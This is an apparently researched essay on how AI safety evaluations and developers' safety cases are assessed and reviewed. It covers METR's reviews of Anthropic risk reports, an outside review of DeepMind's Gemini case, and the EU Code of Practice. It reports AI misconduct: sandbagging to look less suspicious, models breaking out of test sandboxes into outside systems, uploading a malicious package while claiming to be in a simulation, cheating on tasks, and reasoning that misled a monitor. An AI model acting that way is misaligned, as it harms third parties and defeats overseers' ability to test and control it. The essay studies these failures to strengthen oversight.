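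Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to rule out. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On one test, the model succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic tried to raise the score with better prompts, and also tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests, which did slightly worse. Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging because it did not retrain the model specifically for these tasks.

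Anthropic uses the low score on this test as evidence that the model could not have hidden bad intentions during the rest of the assessment. That evidence would be worthless if the model had sandbagged. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because to avoid suspicion the model would have had to do slightly better than its predecessors, but not too much better, probably without mentioning the plan in its reasoning. In a separate test, however, Anthropic found one transcript in which Mythos Preview deliberately chose a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

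### What a clean assessment is worth

A reviewer learns more from a clean assessment if the assessment was likely to detect a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research analysed this likelihood, or the assessment's reliability, in July 2026.

Call the reviewer's initial probability that the model is misaligned *p*, and the chance that the assessment detects a misaligned model *d*. If there are no false alarms, every sound model passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model is misaligned after a clean result is

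*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 5%, so that 50 of every 1,000 models are misaligned. If the assessment detects 90% of them, 5 pass along with the 950 sound models, and the probability of misalignment after a clean result is 5 in 955, or about 0.5%. If it detects only 30%, 35 pass, and the probability is 35 in 985, or about 3.6%, which is little lower than the 5% the reviewer started with. With this weaker assessment, a reviewer who started at 20% would still be at about 15%.

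Testers can estimate *d* by giving a deliberately misaligned model to their own auditors. Anthropic had done four such exercises by April 2026. Its audits detected the misaligned models in the first three but missed the one in the fourth, which was trained to misbehave only in circumstances that the audit did not reproduce. If the four exercises were comparable and independent, three detections out of four would be consistent with any detection rate from about 19% to 99%. That range includes both the 30% and the 90% in the example, so a reviewer cannot tell from these exercises which of the two rates applies to a clean result.

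The exercises were not really comparable either. Anthropic had made an extensive effort to hide the fault in only one of the earlier exercises. The model that the latest audit missed would probably have been noticed in use, because Anthropic's monitoring did detect its behaviour.

A developer can also combine several kinds of assessment. If two assessments each detect half of all misaligned models and their misses are independent, together they detect three-quarters. In the example, a clean result from both would reduce the probability that the model is misaligned from 5% to 1.3%. If they missed exactly the same models, it would fall only to 2.6%, the same as after one assessment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns about this kind of correlation. It also argues that developers of advanced AI can measure alignment only through proxies, such as honesty tests, because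 they cannot safely put a model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does.

In April 2026 Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview could not have kept a consistent set of bad aims hidden from its assessment. It was less sure about misbehaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. For that, it relied more on monitoring the model on real tasks inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. A reader cannot put "moderately confident" into the formula, because it might mean 60% or 90%. Anthropic could have given a range, even a wide one, to show reviewers how much its conclusion depended on that judgement.

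The company's reliance on monitoring has some support. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work more widely as an agent inside the company, and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepts Anthropic's view of this model but thinks a later one might well pass every test while misaligned. He cites the failed exercise as confirmation that this is possible.

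### When a stated condition is false

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the test prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

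A model report that said "the model had no internet access" would have been wrong, and a reviewer could not have discovered this from the report. Even with the logs, Anthropic initially missed an incident. In its September account of the incidents, it explains that its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which models also had internet access. It found a fourth incident in that set in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

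The false condition also affected how the models behaved. During its test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. It used the idea that nothing was real to justify behaving worse, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave better if it suspects a test. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

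Anthropic doubts that Mythos 5 was simply mistaken about whether the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that it was, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In June, Anthropic had rated alignment risk low in its report on the model, but it later admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

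Anthropic has since tested newer models in a simulation of the same incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation. The rates may also be too high, because the software running the simulation tried to bring out bad behaviour. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models is probably meaningful, but Anthropic is cautious about any finer ranking.

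One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The reasoning made the monitor less accurate in this case, although reading a model's reasoning usually helps a reviewer.

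The wording of the instructions may matter as much as the environment. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. Recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of cases, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. That lower figure is not reliable evidence for a business whose own prompt leaves the rules out.

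### Why evaluators still use tests

In autumn 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, also told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can vary. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

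Mallen nevertheless thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that when current models cheat at a task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said evaluation results are among the industry's best forms of evidence on safety. Both views are consistent with doubts about whether results hold outside the test. Mallen's claim is only about why current models cheat, and the real incidents offer some support for it. Anthropic found that its models had pursued only the task they were given and had not tried to hide what they did, although the consequences were serious.

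Some tests also come with evidence that they can detect the behaviour they are meant to detect. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran eight of its released models through it. None attacked. Anthropic also ran a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit faulty tasks, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore bring out the behaviour in at least one kind of badly trained model, so it is less likely that the eight models passed only because the scenario was too artificial. Their results are weaker evidence about a model that might attack for some other reason.

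Tests are also useful for finding faults, which a developer can work on without knowing how often they would appear in real use. Patricia Paskov, of the auditing institute AVERI, described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before deciding whether to release it. Later rounds need new scenarios, because a model may pass the old ones only because the developer trained it on similar situations.

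## Can outside reviewers find the flaws? Reviews of real safety arguments

A developer can repeat that cycle until its model passes every test, but someone else should judge whether the results justify the conclusion. The most detailed published reviews by outsiders cover one safety case from Google DeepMind and a series of risk reports from Anthropic.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This is an inability argument, meant to hold even if the model has such aims.

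DeepMind's argument makes two claims. The first is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to act against the overseers' wishes without their noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and its ability to use that knowledge. The second claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

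DeepMind cited published research and compared AI models with employees to show that both abilities are necessary. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind relied on tests to show that Gemini lacks these abilities. Five tests covered stealth and 11 covered situational awareness. In two of the stealth tests, the model had to hide the traces of a forbidden action or phrase banned content so that an automatic filter would miss it.

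This structure gives DeepMind two chances to be right about the model. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that it lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the reviewer can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one. But if either ability alone were enough to cause severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, and the reviewer's confidence would fall to 81%. The doubts may not be independent either, since a model that deliberately underperformed could spoil both sets of tests. (The percentages are invented.)

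DeepMind named many of the weak points itself. A model might act too fast for human overseers, or write code they cannot understand. Companies might watch AI less closely than they watch people, because there is too much output to check or because oversight costs money. The tests might be too narrow, the human scores came from very few people, and better software around the model might reveal abilities the tests missed. DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future.

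### What the reviewers could not find

Barrett and colleagues published their review of this case in April 2026. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used a method called Assurance 2.0 and found that it worked well. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, helped create the method, so he has a stake in that finding.

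They called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. Even so, they could not find several facts they needed to judge it:

| Missing fact | What DeepMind had published | Consequence for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model card cites the case, but a later DeepMind framework calls the approach exploratory | The reviewers could not tell whether the case had supported a decision to deploy the model |
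| Meaning of "severe harm" | No definition in the case; another DeepMind paper leaves the threshold to society | They set their own: over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident |
| Boundary of the system | Little beyond the model itself | They drew up a system of 11 components, including memory, tools and human reviewers; they think DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model |
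| Meaning of "internal deployment" | No list of teams, uses or oversight arrangements | The model's users might be DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
| Duration | The case covers "immediate successors" within four months | They had no measurable sign by which to tell that it had expired |

The scope of internal deployment affects how strong the evidence has to be. A model that a few researchers use in isolation can do less damage than one that helps maintain Android or Google Search. The reviewers assumed that the stakes were high, but someone at DeepMind could have told them the scope of deployment in one email.

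They also looked for a structured analysis of hazards and an estimate of the remaining risk, and found neither in the paper. DeepMind may have had such documents and not published them, but without access the reviewers could not tell. They spent part of their four person-months reconstructing the missing work. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early on and asked for what was missing.

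Much of the useful criticism took little effort. Before the structured analysis began, each member of the team read the paper alone and wrote down any doubts. These notes contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail, and the members with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more of them. DeepMind's candour also helped, as the company had already named about half of the 20 or so defeaters on the reviewers' list.

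### Can people cause severe harm without stealth?

DeepMind's diagram contains the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If that is true, a model under the same oversight would need more than ordinary human skill to cause such harm. The diagram lists threat modelling and examples as support for this claim, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, so they looked for counterexamples.

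On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a change to an important system got past the ordinary checks without any stealth.

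How much these examples prove depends on the definition of severe harm, which is missing from DeepMind's paper. The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of that, so it is not a counterexample by their own definition. In another paper, DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and it could argue that even the CrowdStrike outage fell short of that.

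Both failures were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, which is harder to get past colleagues because they may notice the intention. A saboteur could disguise a harmful change as an honest mistake, but companies make enormous numbers of changes and very few cause a disaster, so two accidents are weak evidence of how often a saboteur would succeed. They do show that someone can cause very large losses without exceptional stealth. If the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe, that is enough to refute DeepMind's claim as worded.

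The reply about intention would also narrow the argument. According to the reviewers, DeepMind deliberately made its main claim broad because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Accidents are therefore relevant to the claim.

The reviewers also described ways a model could do harm because of a staff mistake. In one, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has a privileged account and an open internet connection, and the agent sends credentials outside. Three months after the review appeared, Anthropic disclosed accidental break-ins that began with a similar mistake. The harm was nowhere near severe, but a test of stealth would not have predicted it, because the models hid nothing.

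### Moderate evidence for a narrow claim

For each claim about Gemini's abilities, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the answers in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They thought probabilities would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to combine.

They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show high-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They gave the same grades to the corresponding claims about situational awareness.

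The reviewers considered two of the five stealth tests informative, those on hiding traces and evading a filter, because a model with real stealth should have done better on both. In a third test, the model had to break rules strategically over a long task, and it might have failed because it planned badly. The reviewers learned little about stealth from the remaining two, partly because success also depended on skills such as persuasion.

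Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness repeated one idea, in which the model could finish its task only by noticing that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. The tests also recorded only what the model did, so a model that understood its situation but chose not to act on it would get the same result as one that didn't understand it. A scheming model would have a reason to fail deliberately.

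The inference from the tests to deployment was even weaker, because DeepMind had mainly tested the model in isolation. A model that cannot work out where it is running may be told in its prompt, or find the answer in notes from an earlier session. The harness can also carry out a plan in steps that each look harmless. With this help, a model might need less skill at stealth and at understanding its situation than DeepMind assumed.

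The two people who graded the evidence said that grading made them examine it more carefully, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful. This is plausible, because a decision-maker who hears that the evidence is "weak" still does not know what to do, whereas a developer can follow an instruction such as "test the model with its memory and tools switched on".

### Deployment standards for a possible research paper

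The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a deployment. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of the complaints are unfair, because few people would expect a research paper to include a full record of hazards or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

Other faults would matter in either kind of document. The abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm, but the diagram says the model "could not" cause it. The diagram also covers severe harm of any kind, not just the harm through scheming that the text discusses. The claim about human oversight needs evidence too.

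A sentence stating the purpose of the case could have prevented the confusion. Anthropic (2025) included one in its first risk report, saying that the report was not "load-bearing" under its safety policy, meaning that no decision depended on it, because the model had not crossed the relevant capability threshold.

The review also came too late to affect DeepMind's decision. The safety case dates from spring 2025 and covered successor models for four months, but the reviewers published almost a year later.

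### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with much more help from the developer. These reports argue in prose that a model poses little risk of a given kind. The earliest, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed whether the company's models might sabotage its work or escape its control in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

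Anthropic showed METR the complete text, a draft review by one of its own teams, sample data from its alignment tests and some internal evidence about the model's capabilities. It also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist but not the answers, which METR could not publish.

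One of the answers turned out to be wrong. METR had asked about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No reader of the public version could have discovered this, and Anthropic itself seems not to have known.

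METR's checks on Anthropic's honesty were less thorough. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare their accounts. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is only partly reassuring. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

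Access to private information sometimes helped Anthropic's case. In early 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic said it had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power. METR initially marked this part of the report as a significant problem. It downgraded the problem to a minor one after Anthropic told it privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had looked over those tasks.

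Anthropic had published a worryingly high score for how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a secret side task during ordinary work. In another private answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological faults and that the true score was probably lower. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that this made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

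### Agreement with the conclusion, doubts about the reasoning

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of these reviews, but it became more critical of the arguments.

METR assessed 15 claims in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It had no significant complaint about the information behind any of them, but it found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight. In the final version of the pilot report, it had found such problems with three of 16 claims. This comparison exaggerates the decline in reasoning quality, because Anthropic had already revised the pilot report in response to METR's comments, while METR found the eight problems in the first version of the Opus 4.6 report it received.

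METR said it was uncertain about one of the main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR's set-up and checks had changed between the two. METR suspected that other bad behaviour remained undetected.

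That suspicion looks reasonable given what Anthropic later admitted about its audits of Claude Mythos 5, although that model's misbehaviour was not the kind METR feared.

METR was most critical of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could automate research and so lead to a catastrophe. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

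METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people could all choose it while thinking that the chance was 40%, so the survey cannot show that the risk is very low.
- The survey announced that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Both may have encouraged reassuring answers.
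- Five people had originally given a more worrying answer. Three thought that the model could probably do the job within three months, and two thought that it already could. Anthropic contacted these five, but not those who had given reassuring answers.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, as Anthropic told METR privately. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

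METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it, and that this might be dangerous enough. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests supported it, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

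Nobody deciding whether to release a model has evidence from months of public use. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about the risk in April, but it does not show that the evidence was good enough when Anthropic released the model in February. A reviewer advising on the release would have had little more than METR's tests and a survey that METR considered poor.

### What METR could tell the public

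For each of the two sabotage reports, METR considered how much Anthropic had removed from the public version, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had fairly weighed the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

In the pilot report, METR found that Anthropic had removed little and had marked every removal in the text. Two of the missing details did matter to METR's assessment: the estimated increase in computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold them but recommended a public summary, which Anthropic added. Readers therefore know what kind of information is missing and which conclusions depend on it.

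The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR mostly accepted these reasons, though it thought the public safety redaction also concerned the company's operational security. It added that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of both METR reviews in early 2026, as well as the right to remove sensitive information. It did not use the veto, and METR reworded only one minor point. Even an unused veto can make reviewers cautious, and readers normally cannot tell whether a company has blocked an unfavourable review. Here readers had some protection because METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had not appeared.

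METR wrote two versions of each review in early 2026. The second version of the sabotage review covers Anthropic's revised text, while the second version of the review on automated research allows for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends the earlier version of the sabotage review, which is good practice because someone who saw only the later one would think Anthropic's original argument was better than it was. Anthropic's revisions to the sabotage report removed two significant objections and six minor ones. The objection about models recognising tests remained, probably because answering it would take new experiments, while Anthropic could answer many of the others by explaining its reasoning or narrowing a claim.

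### Reviews since the summer of 2026

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, including office space and company computers. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can now publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove certain things, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. Later that month METR again questioned a risk report's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

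In early November METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR worked with internal data and staff interviews for about 11 weeks and said it had "unprecedented access". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

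The result supports METR's objection in the spring that AI can accelerate research long before it does all of the work, but it does not show that Opus 4.6 was already doing so.

Readers got less of the evidence this time. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the missing material includes an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. In 2025 METR could tell readers that only two redactions affected its assessment, and it could describe both. In November METR had seen more than ever, but the public had to take important parts of its reasoning on trust.

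### What the two kinds of review cost and find

| Review | Time | Main material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind | Three months part-time, about four person-months | Published documents | Important gaps; only weak support for the claims about deployment |
| METR on the pilot report | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Full text, internal data, written answers, one checklist interview | Agreed; significant problems fell from six to three during the review |
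| METR on Opus 4.6 and sabotage | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Full text, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed; uncertain about one main claim |
| METR on automated research | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Supplementary document, survey questions, private answers | Agreed, but only with evidence from outside the report |

The table doesn't show which kind of review takes less work, because METR gives dates rather than hours worked. Six people working full-time could do the work of Barrett's team in about three weeks, which is as long as METR took to review the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. These figures may not apply to later documents, such as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which is 186 pages long according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

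The reviews differ more clearly in the faults they found than in their costs. Reviewers who saw only published documents found undefined terms, a claim without evidence and tests that repeated one another. METR found similar problems and also learned several facts that no one could have worked out from those documents, such as the training pressure on the model's reasoning and the employee who had not answered the survey question. A regulator with little time could therefore first have several experienced people read the document carefully, then use its access to check the facts the conclusion depends on most.

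Four reviews of two companies' documents are too few to establish how well outside review works. Both companies were willing to face criticism, and a developer with a worse argument might not publish it or invite reviewers. METR carried out all the reviews that involved access, all at Anthropic, so the results may partly depend on that relationship. The reviewers did not show that a developer's conclusion was false in any of the four reviews, so nobody knows whether they would recognise a false one.

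The reviews also cannot show how many faults the reviewers missed. Future reviewers could estimate this by working in two separate teams and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 20 in total. The two lists cover 16 of them, so about four remain. The real number would be higher if some faults are hard for everyone to find. A developer could test for those by planting subtle errors in a draft and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic tested its auditors with deliberately misaligned models.

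## How long the evidence lasts and what the law requires it to say

Even a thoroughly reviewed safety argument describes the system only as it was when it was tested. Afterwards, the developer releases a new version, customers connect it to their own software, and attackers start trying to get past the safeguards. Anyone who reads the argument six months later needs to know whether it still applies.

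### What ends a result's validity

| Event | Claim that may stop being true | Who usually learns of it first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Customers get the model that the developer tested | The developer, in advance |
| New tools or users | The tests gave the model what real users give it, and the threat model covers everyone with access | The developer, unless customers add the tools |
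| Better elicitation | The tests drew out the model's full ability | Whoever discovers the method |
| A way round the safeguards | The safeguards block harmful help | Often an attacker |
| An incident | Any claim that ruled it out | The victim, the developer's monitors, or for a while nobody |

A developer decides when to release a version or add a tool, so it can retest first, but it can't control what outsiders discover. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, without further training. If an outsider had found those settings first, the earlier scores would have been out of date before OpenAI knew.

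A single event rarely invalidates a whole safety case. A new jailbreak refutes the claim that the safeguards work, but not the claim that the model is unable to design a weapon. Better methods of eliciting the model's abilities can refute the claim of inability without weakening the safeguards. The developer should therefore state what would invalidate each claim, rather than give one expiry date for all of them.

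An incident may also show that the evidence was never good enough, as Claude Mythos 5's break-in did for Anthropic's audits of the model.

### Expiry dates, margins and triggers

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. Its great advantage is that it works even if nobody notices a change, but it does not protect against a change made the week after the tests. The length of the period can also be arbitrary. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask how long the period is and why it was chosen.

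A capability margin gives a reason to keep relying on test results until the next test. The developer sets a warning level below the dangerous one and retests regularly, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the "alert threshold" for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either. That assumption is safe only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the progress made between tests.

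Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make a product more useful, so the developer is working to strengthen abilities whose absence keeps the model safe. They want the safety case to include an argument about which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A trigger is an event, named in advance, that obliges the developer to reconsider the evidence. "If the model's abilities change significantly" is a poor trigger because people can argue for months about whether it has happened. "If the model solves more than 38% of this test, or if we give it a terminal with internet access" leaves much less room for argument. Triggers catch sudden changes that a fixed retest date would miss, but only if somebody foresaw those changes and is watching for them. A careful developer would set both a date and triggers, and retest at whichever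 comes first.

### A worked margin

Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs extra safeguards once it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. On 1 March it tests a model, which solves 52 of 200 tasks, or 26%. Over the past year, better prompts, better harnesses and light further training have raised the scores of its models by about two percentage points a month. (All the figures are invented.)

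The obvious calculation divides the gap of 24 points by two points a month and gives the developer a year. That is far too generous:

1. Sampling error alone puts the true score anywhere from 20% to 32%. The developer should start from 32%.
2. A second team, using different methods on some of the tasks, gained another six points. That brings the starting point to 38% and the gap down to 12 points.
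3. Two points a month was an average. In the fastest months the gain was three points, and at that rate the gap closes in four months, on 1 July.
4. Retesting and installing safeguards take a month, so the retest has to begin by 1 June.

The developer has three months, rather than twelve, before it must start work. These assumptions are all pessimistic and unlikely to hold at the same time, but retesting too late leaves a dangerous model on sale without the safeguards it needs, which is worse than spending a few weeks on an unnecessary retest.

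Straight-line forecasts are also misleading when scores are low, because test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at the bottom and fast in the middle. Suppose a model's score rose from 5% to 10% in six months. At five points every six months, it would take four more years to reach 50%. But the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 1/19 to 1/9 in those six months. If the odds keep growing by the same factor, the score will reach 50% in only about 18 more months.

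This arithmetic doesn't cover a newly trained model, which can exceed the whole margin in one step. The deadline should therefore be 1 June or the release of any newly trained model, whichever comes first.

In Europe, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already requires companies that sign it to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the chance that someone gets round the safeguards. The Code gives no figure and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". But a signatory that can foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable must act before it proceeds, so the developer in the example could not release the model in March and put off dealing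 with the June problem.

### Safety cases tied to indicators

In the invented case of model M, someone had to notice that the new terminal had made two assumptions false. A dynamic safety case tries to automate this. The developer links each claim or assumption to a measurement and sets a limit for it in advance. When a measurement crosses its limit, the software marks the claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported until a person has reviewed them.

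The developer could link the assumption that M has no tools to the live product's configuration file. It could link a claim that monitors miss at most one forbidden action in 1,000 to the results of planted attacks that it runs every week. If the RAF had linked the Nimrod's safety case to its records of fuel leaks, the contradiction between them would have been visible at once.

However, an indicator can fail without anyone noticing. A safety case linked to the Anthropic monitor that flagged almost nothing in Mythos 5's break-in would probably have shown no problem. Indicators can also raise too many alarms. If a developer checks 50 indicators every week and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about 26 false alarms a year and may start to dismiss alarms. The indicators therefore need testing, just as the model does. A live safety case also doesn't help an outside reviewer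 who receives only one copy, at release, unless the developer tells the reviewer whenever a claim loses its support.

### Carrying evidence to a similar model

Developers release new versions too often to test each one from scratch, so they reuse evidence from one model for the next. The CAE term for this is substitution.

The similarities that matter between the models depend on the claim. If a strong model fails a well-elicited test, a weaker relative will probably fail it too, but a weak model's failure is little evidence about a stronger one. Test results for a separate filter can apply to both models if they run behind the same filter and produce similar text. Refusal rates transfer poorly between models because they depend on each model's training. Human experts' scores remain usable as long as the questions and conditions are the same.

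Under the Code, a signatory can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one type of risk at a time. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI. The developer needs good knowledge of how it works, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer can show three things:

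- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies is exempt from outside evaluation. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer also does not have to send a new report every six months.

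These conditions are sensible, but they have gaps. OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were on the market before July 2025, so any of them could serve as a reference without having had a full assessment under the Code. Yet Reed and colleagues found large omissions in the developers' reports on biology tests of these models. Being able to use them as references mainly helps developers of smaller models, because the strongest models of late 2026 would score well above all three.

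Small differences can also add up. If a developer releases five models, each two points better than the one before, every step may look negligible even though the last model is eight points above the first. The Code's wording does not seem to prevent this, as long as each model completes its own assessment before it becomes the reference for the next. Reviewers can guard against it by asking for a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested.

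If a reference model loses its status, for instance because someone finds it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to keep selling a model after losing the main evidence for its safety. A serious incident involving a similar model is also a reason to update the report, so the developer may have to act sooner.

### What the EU Code asks a model report to contain

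The Code goes into more detail about the document than many developers do. By the time a signatory puts one of the most advanced models on the market, it should have given the AI Office a report that includes:

- the versions on sale, how people are expected to use them, and the system prompt
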